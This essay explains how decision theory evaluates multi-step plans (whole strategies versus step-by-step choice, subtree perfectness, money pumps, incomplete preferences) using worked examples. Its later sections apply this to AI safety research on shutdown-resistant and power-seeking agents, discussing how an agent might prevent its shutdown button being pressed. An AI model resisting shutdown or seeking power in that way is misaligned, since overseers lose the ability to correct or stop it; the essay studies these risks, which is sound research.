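# Judging whole strategies or single actions: how decision theory evaluates multi-step plans, and what follows for evaluating AI agents

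## Two ways to evaluate a plan

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. Much of the theory deals with single choices, but many practical decisions come in stages. For example, a doctor orders a test, reads the result and then chooses a treatment. There are two standard ways to evaluate a plan for such a problem. In normal-form evaluation, the agent lists every complete plan before anything happens, compares them as wholes and picks the best. In extensive-form evaluation, the agent judges the available actions separately at each choice, either when it reaches that choice or by imagining that it has.

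In the standard model, a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For such an agent, both methods recommend the same actions in an ordinary problem, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. The choice matters much more when the agent's preferences, beliefs, memory or surroundings differ from the standard case. The plan that looks best as a whole can then include a step that looks wrong when the agent has to take it.

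Researchers on AI agents use the same ideas. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models an agent as moving through a diagram of choices and chance events. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) has agents built on language models play games with hidden information, and scores them at every decision point by how far their play is from a near-optimal strategy that a computer can work out.

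### A walk in the Lake District

*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses an example small enough to solve by hand. Someone is going for a walk in the Lake District tomorrow, and it may rain. If she takes a waterproof, the day has a utility of 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather. If she leaves it at home, the utility is 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. Utility measures how good each outcome is by her own standards. Before deciding, she can buy a newspaper with a forecast, which predicts either rain or no rain. Buying the newspaper reduces her utility by 1, whatever the weather.

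A decision tree shows this in the order it happens. Squares mark where the walker chooses, circles mark where chance decides, and the payoffs are at the ends of the branches. This tree starts with a square for whether to buy the paper. If she does not buy it, next come a square for the waterproof and then a circle for the weather. If she buys it, next comes a circle for the forecast, and each of the two forecasts leads to its own square for the waterproof and its own circles for the weather. A subtree is the part of the tree that remains once she has reached a given point. After she has read a forecast of rain, for example, the subtree contains only the choice about the waterproof and the uncertainty about the weather.

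A strategy specifies a choice at every decision point in the tree. AI researchers usually call this a policy. The walker has six strategies that differ in what she might actually do, and each determines her payoff for every combination of forecast and weather.

Huntley and Troffaes give no probabilities, since their theorems do not require any. Suppose that the chance of rain is 50%, and that the forecast is right 80% of the time whether or not it rains. A correct forecast of rain then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and so does a correct forecast of dry weather. Each of the two mistakes has probability 0.1.

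| Strategy | Rain forecast, rain (0.4) | Rain forecast, dry (0.1) | Dry forecast, rain (0.1) | Dry forecast, dry (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paper, take the waterproof | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| No paper, leave it | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Buy the paper, take it regardless | 9 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 11.5 |
| Buy the paper, leave it regardless | 4 | 19 | 4 | 19 | 11.5 |
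| Buy the paper, follow the forecast | 9 | 14 | 4 | 19 | 13 |
| Buy the paper, do the opposite | 4 | 19 | 9 | 14 | 10 |

The table gives the normal-form solution. Following the forecast has an expected value of 0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 19 = 13, while the best plan without the paper has an expected value of 12.5. The walker should therefore buy the paper and follow the forecast.

To solve the same tree in extensive form, she works from the last choices back to the first, which is called backward induction. Suppose she has read a forecast of rain. The chance of rain is now 0.4 out of 0.5, or 80%, so taking the waterproof is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10 and leaving it is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 19 = 7. She would take it. After a dry forecast, the chance of rain is 20%, so taking the waterproof is worth 13 and leaving it is worth 16. She would leave it. If she never bought the paper,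 both options are worth 12.5. She then replaces each subtree with its best value. The two forecasts are equally likely, so buying the paper is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 13, and not buying it is worth 12.5. Both the recommended plan and its value are the same as before.

Backward induction saves a lot of work in larger problems. If the newspaper could print ten forecasts, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to respond, and normal-form evaluation would require comparing them all. A walker who worked backwards would make ten small comparisons, one for each forecast. Jaffray (2013) warns in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* that comparing all strategies directly may be computationally intractable even in medium-sized problems.

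### Why expected utility makes the methods agree

The two calculations add up the same numbers with the brackets in different places. In the table, the rain forecast contributes 0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 14 = 5 to the value of following the paper's advice. In the backward calculation it contributes 0.5 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14), which is also 5. Jaffray writes the general rule as an equation:

Σᵢ P(eᵢ) u(cᵢ) = Σⱼ P(Aⱼ) [ Σ P(eᵢ | Aⱼ) u(cᵢ) ]

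The left side is the expected utility of a whole strategy, which is the sum over all cases eᵢ of the probability of eᵢ times the utility u of its consequence cᵢ. The right side groups the same cases by the piece of news Aⱼ that the agent might receive, and the inner sum runs over the cases in each group. The value of a plan is therefore a weighted sum of the values of its branches.

Because a plan's expected utility is a sum over its branches, improving one branch raises the total by the same amount whatever the other branches contain. Suppose a walker buys the paper but plans to carry her waterproof whatever it forecasts. If she decides instead to leave it behind after a dry forecast, that branch goes from 13 to 16. The branch has a weight of one half, so the plan gains 1.5 and goes from 11.5 to 13. If she had been planning to do the opposite of what the paper advised, the same change would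 also have gained her 1.5, from 10 to 11.5. The best strategy therefore contains the best action in each branch she might reach, and combining those actions gives the best strategy. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes the same feature from the agent's side: an expected utility maximiser has a fixed ranking of subtrees, which does not depend on the larger tree or on what the agent has done before.

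The argument assumes that the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, as the walker did when she moved from 50% to 80%. It also assumes that every weight is greater than zero. If the newspaper never predicted rain, the rain-forecast branch would add nothing to the sum, and a strategy with a foolish instruction for that branch would score as well as one with a sensible instruction. Finally, it assumes that the agent's choices don't affect how likely the events are. Buying a newspaper has no effect on the weather, but buying better locks does change the probability of a burglary, as Huntley (2011) points out in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*, a doctoral thesis that treats the newspaper example at greater length.

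Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) gives the classical statement that the two forms are equivalent. Its opening chapter covers "the two basic modes of analysis". In a memoir, *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalls that he drew decision trees because many Harvard Business School students were bright but had little mathematics. In his standard tree, the decision maker chooses an experiment, sees its result, chooses an action, and then learns the truth. The newspaper branch has the same shape, with the forecast as the experiment.

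Raiffa also explains why he made little use of trees in his earlier job at Columbia. The statisticians there accepted only probabilities that they could read as long-run frequencies. They would have accepted that the forecast is right 80% of the time, but not that tomorrow's chance of rain is 50%. Without the 50% figure, the walker cannot work out how likely rain is after seeing the forecast, so she cannot use backward induction. She can still compare whole strategies by how they do on average in each kind of weather. Buying the paper and following its forecast averages 8 in rain and 18 in dry weather. Without the paper, taking the waterproof averages 10 and 15, and leaving it at home averages 5 and 20.

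One rule for choosing on this basis is minimax regret, which selects the strategy whose largest possible shortfall, compared with the best strategy for the actual weather, is smallest. Following the forecast falls short by 2 in either weather, while each of the other five strategies can fall short by 5 or more, so under this rule she should buy the paper and follow it. But if she applies the rule again after reading the forecast, taking the waterproof could fall short by 5 if the day is dry, and leaving it could fall short by 5 if it rains. The two options tie, so the rule no longer gives her a reason to follow the forecast she paid for. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that this is a practical problem in econometrics, where a researcher who has adopted such a rule in advance may want to depart from it after seeing the data.

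### When several options are acceptable

Expected utility assigns a number to every strategy, so any two can be compared. Many other ways of choosing leave some pairs unranked. To cover them all, Huntley and Troffaes use choice functions, which are rules that select the acceptable options from any set. A choice function may accept several options without ranking them. The only requirement is that it accept at least one.

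Suppose the walker will only say that the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%, and she accepts any strategy that is best for at least one figure in that range. The best strategy is to skip the paper and leave the waterproof if the chance is below 40%, to buy the paper and follow it if the chance is between 40% and 60%, and to skip the paper and take the waterproof if the chance is above 60%. She therefore accepts all three strategies, and the rule gives her no way to choose among them.

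A more cautious choice function rejects a strategy only when another does at least as well in every column of the table and better in at least one. It rejects buying the paper and ignoring it, since the walker could do the same thing without the paper and be better off by 1 whatever happened. The other four strategies remain, including doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests, which comes out ahead when the forecast is wrong.

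With rules like these, it matters whether a solution lists strategies or moves. A normal-form solution is a set of acceptable strategies, from which the agent picks one at the start. An extensive-form solution is a set of acceptable moves at each choice, and the agent picks a move only on reaching that choice. The cautious rule accepts both following the forecast and doing the opposite, so after either forecast, taking the waterproof and leaving it are each part of an accepted strategy. If the walker kept only a list of acceptable moves, she could buy the paper and take the waterproof regardless of the forecast, which is one of the two strategies she had rejected. Huntley and Troffaes work out exactly which choice functions avoid this mismatch.

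Even under expected utility, normal and extensive form differ slightly when strategies tie. Huntley's thesis solves the walker's tree with slightly different probabilities, under which the newspaper is worth buying at any price below 1.2. At exactly 1.2, three strategies are equally good. In normal form the walker has to pick one of them today, whereas in extensive form she only has to decide today whether to buy the newspaper. If she doesn't buy it, she can wait until tomorrow to decide about the waterproof. The acceptable actions are the same in both forms, which differ only in when she breaks the tie.

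### Keeping to a plan

Choosing a strategy at the start does not ensure that the agent will carry it out. Jaffray points out that an agent at any decision point can enforce only the next step, and its future selves decide the later ones. An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at every later choice the plan leads to. The walker is dynamically consistent because, after either forecast, she still wants to do what she had planned.

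The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the story of Homer's Ulysses to distinguish three ways of dealing with later choices. Ulysses has to sail past the island of the sirens. He can have his crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained and then either carry on home or stay on the island for good. He most wants to sail unrestrained and carry on home, but he knows that the sirens' song will change what he wants.

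A naive chooser picks whichever plan looks best at each step, without asking whether he will stick to it. A naive Ulysses sails unrestrained and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts his own later choices and plans around them, so a sophisticated Ulysses rejects his favourite plan and has himself tied up. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start and keeps to it, even when another action would look better judged on its own.

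Defenders of resolute choice usually recommend it to agents whose preferences stay the same but do not follow expected utility, and who would otherwise keep wanting to depart from their plans. Ulysses is a different case, because the song changes his desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is doubtful about resolute choice even for agents whose preferences stay the same. If an agent really prefers another action at the time, it is hard to see what choosing against that preference would mean, and if the agent cares about honouring commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes. Jaffray, who is more sympathetic, replies that an agent's successive selves share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, so they should find it easier to cooperate than separate people do. That seems right, but it does less to explain why the last self should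 follow the plan, since it has no later self to cooperate with.

The walker buys the paper and follows it whether she plans afresh, predicts her own choices or sticks to her original plan.

### Three ways for a strategy to go unused

Much of the disagreement between the two methods concerns strategies that nobody carries out, and the phrase "never executed" can mean three different things.

It may mean that the agent considered the strategy and rejected it in favour of another, as the walker does with five of her six. Under expected utility, a rejected strategy has no further influence. Removing "do the opposite" from the table leaves the values and order of the other five rows unchanged. Whether this holds for other kinds of agent depends on how they compare options, and in particular on the comparison set, meaning the strategies against which they judge a given strategy.

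It may also mean that the agent adopts a strategy containing an instruction for a situation that does not arise. Sometimes this happens by chance. The walker plans to take her waterproof if the paper predicts rain, but it predicts dry weather, so she never uses that part of the plan. It still mattered when she was deciding whether to buy the paper, because the 10 she could expect after a rain forecast is part of the 13. In other cases, the agent's own earlier choice prevents the situation from arising. Game theorists normally define a strategy so that it covers even the situations that it rules out itself. *Representation of Games*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that otherwise we would not know what the player would have done in those situations. By that definition the walker has sixteen strategies, since her tree has four squares with two options each. The table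 lists only six because it uses what the notes call reduced-form strategies, which leave out instructions for squares that the strategy itself makes unreachable. The shorter list is enough for someone walking alone, because once she has bought the newspaper, what she would have done without it does not affect her payoff. Huntley's analysis likewise sets aside choices that the agent would never choose to reach. In a game the longer list can matter, because other players may act on what they expect her to do in the situations her strategy rules out.

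Finally, an agent may be unable to rely on itself to finish a plan. Ulysses' favorite plan is to sail unrestrained to the island and then continue home. He would reach the island as planned, free to leave, but would then abandon the plan. A naive Ulysses still counts the plan among his options and sets out on it, while a sophisticated Ulysses excludes it.

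## An option turned down that still limits the next choice

When an agent leaves some options unranked, an offer it has already refused can affect what it should do next. Huntley and Troffaes show this with a decision tree that has only three outcomes. A street trader's choices can have the same structure. This morning a supplier offers her a box of umbrellas to sell tomorrow. If she refuses, she will visit a wholesaler in the afternoon and buy either the same umbrellas at a higher price or a box of sunglasses. She has room for only one box, and her profit depends on tomorrow's weather.

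| Option | Profit in rain | Profit in dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| Z: the supplier's umbrellas, this morning | 3 | 1 |
| X: the same umbrellas from the wholesaler | 2 | 0 |
| Y: sunglasses from the wholesaler | 0 | 3 |

The trader will not put a probability on rain. Like the more cautious walker, she rejects an option only when another does at least as well in every kind of weather and better in at least one. Z beats X by 1 whatever the weather. Y does better than X and Z, the two boxes of umbrellas, in dry weather and worse in rain, so she cannot rank it against either.

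Suppose she compares whole plans in the morning. She rejects X because Z is available and better, and keeps Y and Z. She may therefore either take the supplier's umbrellas or turn them down and buy sunglasses.

Now suppose she has turned him down and judges the afternoon's choice by itself. Only X and Y remain, and neither beats the other, so she may buy either. If she buys the umbrellas, she pays 1 more than the supplier would have charged her for the same goods. She followed her rule both times, yet she is worse off in any weather than if she had accepted the first offer.

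A trader with a definite probability of rain, p, cannot get into this position. The supplier's umbrellas are worth 1 + 2p to her, the wholesaler's 2p, and the sunglasses 3(1 − p). She would refuse the supplier only if rain were at most 40% likely, but would buy the wholesaler's umbrellas in the afternoon only if it were at least 60% likely.

The problem remains when the agent uses a range of probabilities. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012) describes a choice between a sure gain of 2 and a second stage, which offers either a sure gain of 1 or a bet that wins or loses 5. The agent thinks the chance of winning is either 80% or 20%, so the bet is worth 3 or −3 on average, and she accepts any option that is best on at least one of those estimates. At the start she accepts the sure 2 or the bet. Once she has refused the 2, she also accepts the sure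 1, because it beats the bet on the 20% estimate.

### When an agent can ignore the past

Both examples lack subtree perfectness, the property that a subtree has the same solution whether the agent solves it alone or as part of a larger tree. Huntley and Troffaes write it as an equation:

st_N(norm(T)) = norm(st_N(T))

Here T is the whole tree, norm gives the set of acceptable plans, and st_N keeps only the part of a tree or plan from point N onwards. The equation must hold at every point that some acceptable plan reaches. At the trader's afternoon choice, the right side is {X, Y}, but the left side is {Y} because sunglasses are the only afternoon purchase in a plan she accepted in the morning.

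This causes practical problems. Someone who took over the stall at noon would have to ask what had happened that morning to know whether it was acceptable to buy the wholesaler's umbrellas. And if a new option turned up in the afternoon, the trader might have to solve the whole day's problem again, whereas an agent with subtree perfectness would have to solve only the part that remained.

Huntley and Troffaes prove that a choice function gives subtree perfect solutions in every tree if and only if it has three properties. They assume that the agent's choices do not influence events and that every branch is possible. Below, M is a menu of options, each of which pays some amount in each possible state of the world, and opt(M | A) is the set of options the agent finds acceptable once it knows that event A has happened.

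The conditioning property is mostly a technicality. If two options pay the same in every state where A holds, the agent cannot accept one and reject the other once it knows A:

If G and H are in M, G = H on A, and G ∈ opt(M | A), then H ∈ opt(M | A).

The intersection property is about shrinking a menu. Suppose some options disappear and at least one acceptable option remains. The acceptable options in the smaller menu S must then be exactly the ones that were acceptable before and are still there:

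If S ⊆ M and opt(M | A) ∩ S ≠ ∅, then opt(S | A) = opt(M | A) ∩ S.

The trader violates this property. She accepts Y and Z from {X, Y, Z}. When Z is no longer available, the property requires her to accept only Y, but she also accepts X.

The mixture property is about chance. Suppose the agent will get to choose from M if A happens, and will receive some fixed option W if it does not. What it would have received in the other case must make no difference to which members of M it accepts:

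opt(A·M ⊕ Ā·W | B) = A·opt(M | A ∩ B) ⊕ Ā·W

A·M ⊕ Ā·W is the menu of options that each pay what some member of M pays if A happens, and what W pays otherwise. B is whatever the agent already knows. The trader satisfies this property, because two options that pay the same if A does not happen can differ only in what they pay if it does. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, violates it. Suppose someone gets 0 if a coin lands tails, and a choice between 2 and 1 if it lands heads. Before the toss, planning to take the 2 and planning to take the 1 both have a worst case of 0, so a maximin chooser accepts either plan. After heads, she accepts only the 2. Peter Hammond had earlier reached very similar conditions by starting from an agent's choices at each point in a decision tree.

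### Why the intersection property requires a complete ranking

Huntley and Troffaes use the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that a choice function has the intersection property only if it picks the top options in some complete ranking, with ties allowed. The proof first defines G as at least as good as H if the agent accepts G when offered just those two. The agent has to accept something from every menu, so this relation covers every pair.

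The remaining step is to show that the relation is transitive. Suppose G is at least as good as H, H is at least as good as K, and the agent is offered all three.

- If it accepts K, then by the intersection property its choice from {H, K} is whatever it accepted from the three, less G. It accepts H from that pair, so it must have accepted H from the three.
- If it accepts H, the same reasoning about {G, H} shows that it must have accepted G.
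- So it accepts G in every case. Removing H from the menu leaves G acceptable, which means that G is at least as good as K.

The trader accepts either option from {X, Y} and either from {Y, Z}. In a complete ranking, both pairs would be ties, so X would tie with Z. But Z is plainly better than X. No complete ranking fits what she accepts, because she can regard neither of two options as better without regarding them as equally good.

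So any rule that leaves options unranked in this way must fail subtree perfectness in some tree, though not necessarily in every tree. Huntley and Troffaes show that it is enough to check two simple shapes: one choice followed directly by another, and a chance event followed by a choice on one of its branches. Several rules that allow unranked options pass the check on the second shape, as long as the events have positive probability. Many real problems have this second shape, since people often observe some data and then make a single decision. A doctor waiting for a test result, for example, could leave some treatments unranked without facing the trader's difficulty.

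### Backward induction still finds the right plans

Backward induction still works when the trader's afternoon solution differs from her morning one, provided she keeps sets of plans at each step. At each point, Huntley and Troffaes's procedure removes only the plans that the agent rejects there and carries the rest back to the previous point.

The trader starts with the afternoon choice, where she compares X and Y and keeps both. She then moves back to the morning choice, adds Z and compares all three. Z eliminates X, which leaves {Y, Z}, the same answer she got by comparing whole plans. X survived the afternoon comparison because Z wasn't included, but she could eliminate it in the morning comparison because Z was still available.

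Huntley and Troffaes prove a separate theorem about when this works in every tree. The conditions are weaker than those for subtree perfectness. Besides a relaxed version of conditioning, the choice function needs these three properties:

- Removing rejected options changes nothing: if opt(M | A) ⊆ S ⊆ M, then opt(S | A) = opt(M | A).
- An option that is acceptable in a large menu is acceptable in any smaller menu that contains it: if S ⊆ M, then opt(S | A) ⊇ opt(M | A) ∩ S.
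- The mixture property holds in one direction: opt(A·M ⊕ Ā·W | B) ⊆ A·opt(M | A ∩ B) ⊕ Ā·W.

None of these requires a complete ranking, and the trader's rule satisfies them all. Removing options from her menu can make a rejected option acceptable, as removing Z does for X, but it can never make an acceptable option unacceptable.

So a weaker kind of consistency still holds. Every plan the trader accepts in the morning includes an afternoon choice that she will still find acceptable when she judges the afternoon alone. The set of choices those plans allow, {Y}, lies inside the set she finds acceptable in the afternoon, {X, Y}. Unlike Ulysses, she will not want to abandon her plan, but comparing X and Y in the afternoon gives her no reason to keep to it either.

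Huntley and Troffaes regard subtree perfectness as desirable and think one should hesitate before giving it up. They also concede that a solution made of whole plans might suit only someone who cannot change her mind, such as a person who leaves instructions for others. For those who want to choose step by step, they mention a proposal by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. The agent works backwards, and wherever it would accept several options, it treats its later choice as a chance event it knows nothing about. Under this method, the trader may still turn down the supplier and then buy the more expensive umbrellas. Turning him down might lead to sunglasses and a dry day, for a profit of 3, so Z does not beat it in every case, and the method does not rule out the umbrellas afterwards.

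### The same tree as a money pump

The trader's choices can be restated as a well-known argument against incomplete preferences. The wholesaler's umbrellas are A, the supplier's cheaper ones are A+, and the sunglasses are B. The agent prefers A+ to A and does not rank B against either. It starts with A+. Someone offers to swap it for B, and the agent has no objection, so it accepts. The same person then offers to swap B for A, and the agent accepts again. It has now traded A+ for A, and the other party has gained the difference in value. Philosophers call a sequence like this a money pump.

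The gap between B and the other two options is different from indifference. If the agent thought A and B exactly equal, it would prefer A+ to B, because any improvement to A would break the tie. An agent with a gap may still be unable to rank the options after a small improvement. For example, the trader still cannot rank umbrellas against sunglasses after the umbrellas get better by 1 in all weathers.

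Some writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. They argue that capable agents will not follow strategies that leave them worse off by their own standards. Since agents with incomplete preferences are liable to follow such strategies, these writers conclude that capable agents will come to have complete preferences. With further steps of the same kind, they conclude that capable agents will come to maximise expected utility.

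The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the claim about incomplete preferences. The agent's preferences allow each swap in the money pump but never require one, so the agent can avoid the loss by adopting a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, the trader who has turned down A+ would take the sunglasses rather than buy A.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its later options. Suppose the policy did force the trader to take B when she preferred A. She prefers A+ to A, so by transitivity she would also prefer A+ to B. Everything on offer in the afternoon would then be worse than A+, and she would have known that in the morning and kept A+. The usual objection to resolute choice does not apply here, because she has no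 preference for A over B, and her memory of the morning only settles a choice that her preferences leave open.

One can still ask why she should break the deadlock that way. By the afternoon the supplier has gone, and A is no worse than B among the things she can still buy. If only the options ahead of her matter, buying the more expensive umbrellas is no mistake, and neither was refusing the cheaper ones. The mistake is doing both, and only someone comparing whole plans can see it. An agent that never compares whole plans can do what its preferences allow at every step and still lose money.

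### A rule with a memory

Sami Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality turns the idea into a general rule for agents with incomplete preferences. It builds on a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls Strong Maximality. Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, only Suzumura consistent. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, ends in an option that the agent strictly prefers to the first. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always permits at least one option if and only if preferences meet this condition.

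An agent following Petersen's rule does this at each choice:

1. It lists the plans that are still available.
2. It removes every plan that is strictly worse than another on the list. It then removes any plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has removed, and repeats this until nothing more goes.
3. It looks back at the start of the tree. If a remaining plan failed step 2 there, and another remaining plan passed it, the agent removes the one that failed.
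4. It picks any plan that is left.

In the morning the trader lists A+, A and B. She removes A because it is strictly worse than A+. She keeps B because she cannot rank it against A, which is different from considering the two equally good. There is no earlier point to look back to, so she may choose A+ or B. Suppose she chooses B and turns the supplier down. In the afternoon she lists A and B, and step 2 removes neither. At step 3 she looks back and sees that she removed A in the morning but kept B, so she removes A again and buys sunglasses.

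Without the third step, she would be back in the money pump. Petersen proves that, with this step included, a plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable at each later choice it leads to, and no plan that was unacceptable at the start becomes acceptable later. The result also covers trees with chance events, under some conditions. For example, if the agent replans at each step, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent intends to do after it. A version that uses backward induction does not need that restriction.

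The rule can also eliminate an option because of an offer that has not yet arrived, whereas in the trader's original tree the offer had already gone. Suppose the agent now starts with A. It can keep A or swap it for B, and if it swaps, it can later exchange B for A+. Because A+ is available, the rule eliminates A at the outset, so the agent has to give up A for B, even though it does not rank those two. It can then keep B or exchange it for A+.

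### Does the agent end up with complete preferences?

Thornley has a practical reason to care about this, since advanced AI agents might resist shutdown so that they can achieve more. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses Thornley's 2024 result about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or stop anyone from pressing it. Among other things, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and menu-independent, meaning that its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. Under these assumptions, the agent acts on its preferences between the prospects that each action leads to. If it thinks it will do more good by staying on, it prevents the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that some philosophers and economists reject one or another of the assumptions. The trader satisfies menu-independence because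 her preferences are the same whatever is on offer, and only her choices depend on what she has turned down.

Thornley's proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times. The agent would still rank outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time, so it could do useful work. It should then be unwilling to give up anything to bring shutdown forward or put it off. The plan fails if this gap in the agent's preferences closes as the agent makes more and more choices, which Petersen calls trammelling.

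The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents have an incentive to close such gaps themselves. They imagine sharing a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least of the three and Lorell likes it most. So as a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and do not rank anchovy against either. Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

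Suppose Wentworth and Lorell start with mushroom on 100 of 200 evenings and anchovy on the other 100. In advance, Wentworth agrees to allow 20 swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell agrees to allow 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. They still eat anchovy on 100 evenings, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 evenings, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell use a random procedure to strike this balance for any set of offers. They conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences would commit itself to filling them in, and would keep doing so until it behaved as if it were maximising a utility function.

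Thornley replies that the pair lose out only because they consider one swap at a time. An agent that foresaw both swaps would go from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni without a contract, while one that didn't would not know it had missed anything and so would be under no pressure to change. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer or training process might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but that is different from capable agents completing their own.

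Wentworth's answer is that real agents may look ahead without knowing which offers they will get. Suppose an agent can keep A or swap it for B, after which there is a 50% chance that someone will offer A+ for B. If it would accept that offer, swapping gives it an even chance of A+ or B. It seems as though it ought to swap, since it would do better than A half the time and would otherwise get something no worse. Thornley denies that it must, because the principle behind this thought treats an unranked result as "no worse", and that leads in a circle. Let a plus or minus sign mark a slightly better or worse version of an option. By the same principle, the agent would have to prefer:

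- B to a coin toss between B− and A+, since B beats B− and is unranked against A+;
- that coin toss to A, since A+ beats A and B− is unranked against it;
- A to a coin toss between A− and B+;
- that second coin toss to B.

The agent would have to prefer B to B. Thornley's argument shows that the obvious reason for calling it a mistake to keep A would also justify false conclusions. It does not show that keeping A is wise.

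Petersen's own case against trammelling starts from the difference between what an agent may do and what it happens to do. A hungry and thirsty mule stands between hay and water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. In the same way, an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality through a tree it knows is only carrying out one of several plans that were open to it at the start.

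Petersen concedes that surprises can narrow an agent's choices. Suppose the trader turned down A+ for B this morning without knowing that the wholesaler existed, and then discovers that she could exchange her sunglasses for A. An extended version of the rule, which takes the earlier offer into account, makes her keep B, although she has never ranked it against A. Petersen proves that this narrowing is limited if the options can be sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. The agent then always remains free to choose among the best options of the different classes, here A+ and B, whenever they are available. But options often can't be sorted this way. Suppose the trader could also pay for her pitch and sell nothing, which would be worse than selling either umbrellas or sunglasses. She could compare that option with both, so umbrellas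 and sunglasses could no longer be kept in separate classes.

Wentworth thinks this answers the wrong question, because what matters for shutdown is how the agent behaves once it is running. If it picks a plan at the start in which nobody presses the button, and then carries that plan out, it may stop people from pressing the button just as an agent with complete preferences would. On this view, the rule only moves trammelling to the first moment. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans does not by itself make an agent safe to shut down, and points out that Thornley's proposal adds requirements on how the agent chooses between uncertain prospects. The freedom at the start matters because it shows which outcomes the agent does not mind exchanging for one another, and those further requirements depend on it.

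Both are partly right. The gap is real, and it shows when the agent's choices are compared across different problems. Given A, A+ and B, the agent might choose A+ or B, but so might an agent that considered those two exactly equal. If the options are instead A+, B and an improved B+, the agent that considered A+ and B equal must choose B+, while the agent with the gap may still choose A+. In a single run, though, an observer could always find a complete ranking that fits what the agent did. An operator reaching for the button faces only that single run, so Wentworth's test seems more relevant to safety. The longer the stretch of activity an agent plans as one tree, the more of its choices it settles at the start.

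*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead proposes giving shutdown instructions lexical priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could make up for disobeying them. Lexical priority does not by itself leave any options unranked. Words in a dictionary have a complete order, even though the first letter always outweighs the rest. An agent could therefore have this safeguard without facing the trader's problem, which would arise only if the agent also left some options unranked.

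### Ranking subtrees and seeking power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether agents with very different final goals would all tend to seek power. Tarsney assumes that the agents maximise expected utility and so rank subtrees in a fixed order. In Tarsney's simplest definition, one subtree gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful subtree. Survival roughly fits this definition of greater power, since an agent that is still running can usually do nothing and get the outcome that would have occurred without it, and can do other things too.

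The trader has no fixed ranking of subtrees. If she arrives at the wholesaler without an earlier offer, she may buy either box. If she arrives after turning down the supplier, Petersen's rule allows her only the sunglasses. Part of Tarsney's result would still hold for an agent like her. Moving to the subtree with more options is always acceptable, because every acceptable plan is available there. An expected utility maximiser has to move there whenever the extra options include a better one. But an agent with gaps in its preferences may stay if the extra options are merely unranked against what it already has, and Thornley's proposal relies on that difference.

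Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption and doubts the usual defence of it, which is that training will eliminate any other kind of agent because such agents are open to sure losses. The trader's example supports that doubt, because she can leave umbrellas and sunglasses unranked and never pay the wholesaler's higher price, as long as she remembers what she turned down in the morning.

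## The Allais gamble played in two stages

The trader got into difficulty because she left some options unranked. Someone who can rank every option may still plan one thing and then want to do another, if she weighs risk in a way that departs from expected utility. The standard example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices between gambles. In dollars, they are:

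| Option | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second. Both choices seem sensible, but no expected utility maximiser could make both. Let u be the utility of a prize, with u($0) = 0. The options in the first choice share an 89% chance of $1M, which cancels out, so taking the sure million requires 0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M). Taking the riskier gamble in the second choice requires the opposite, 0.10 u($5M) > 0.11 u($1M).

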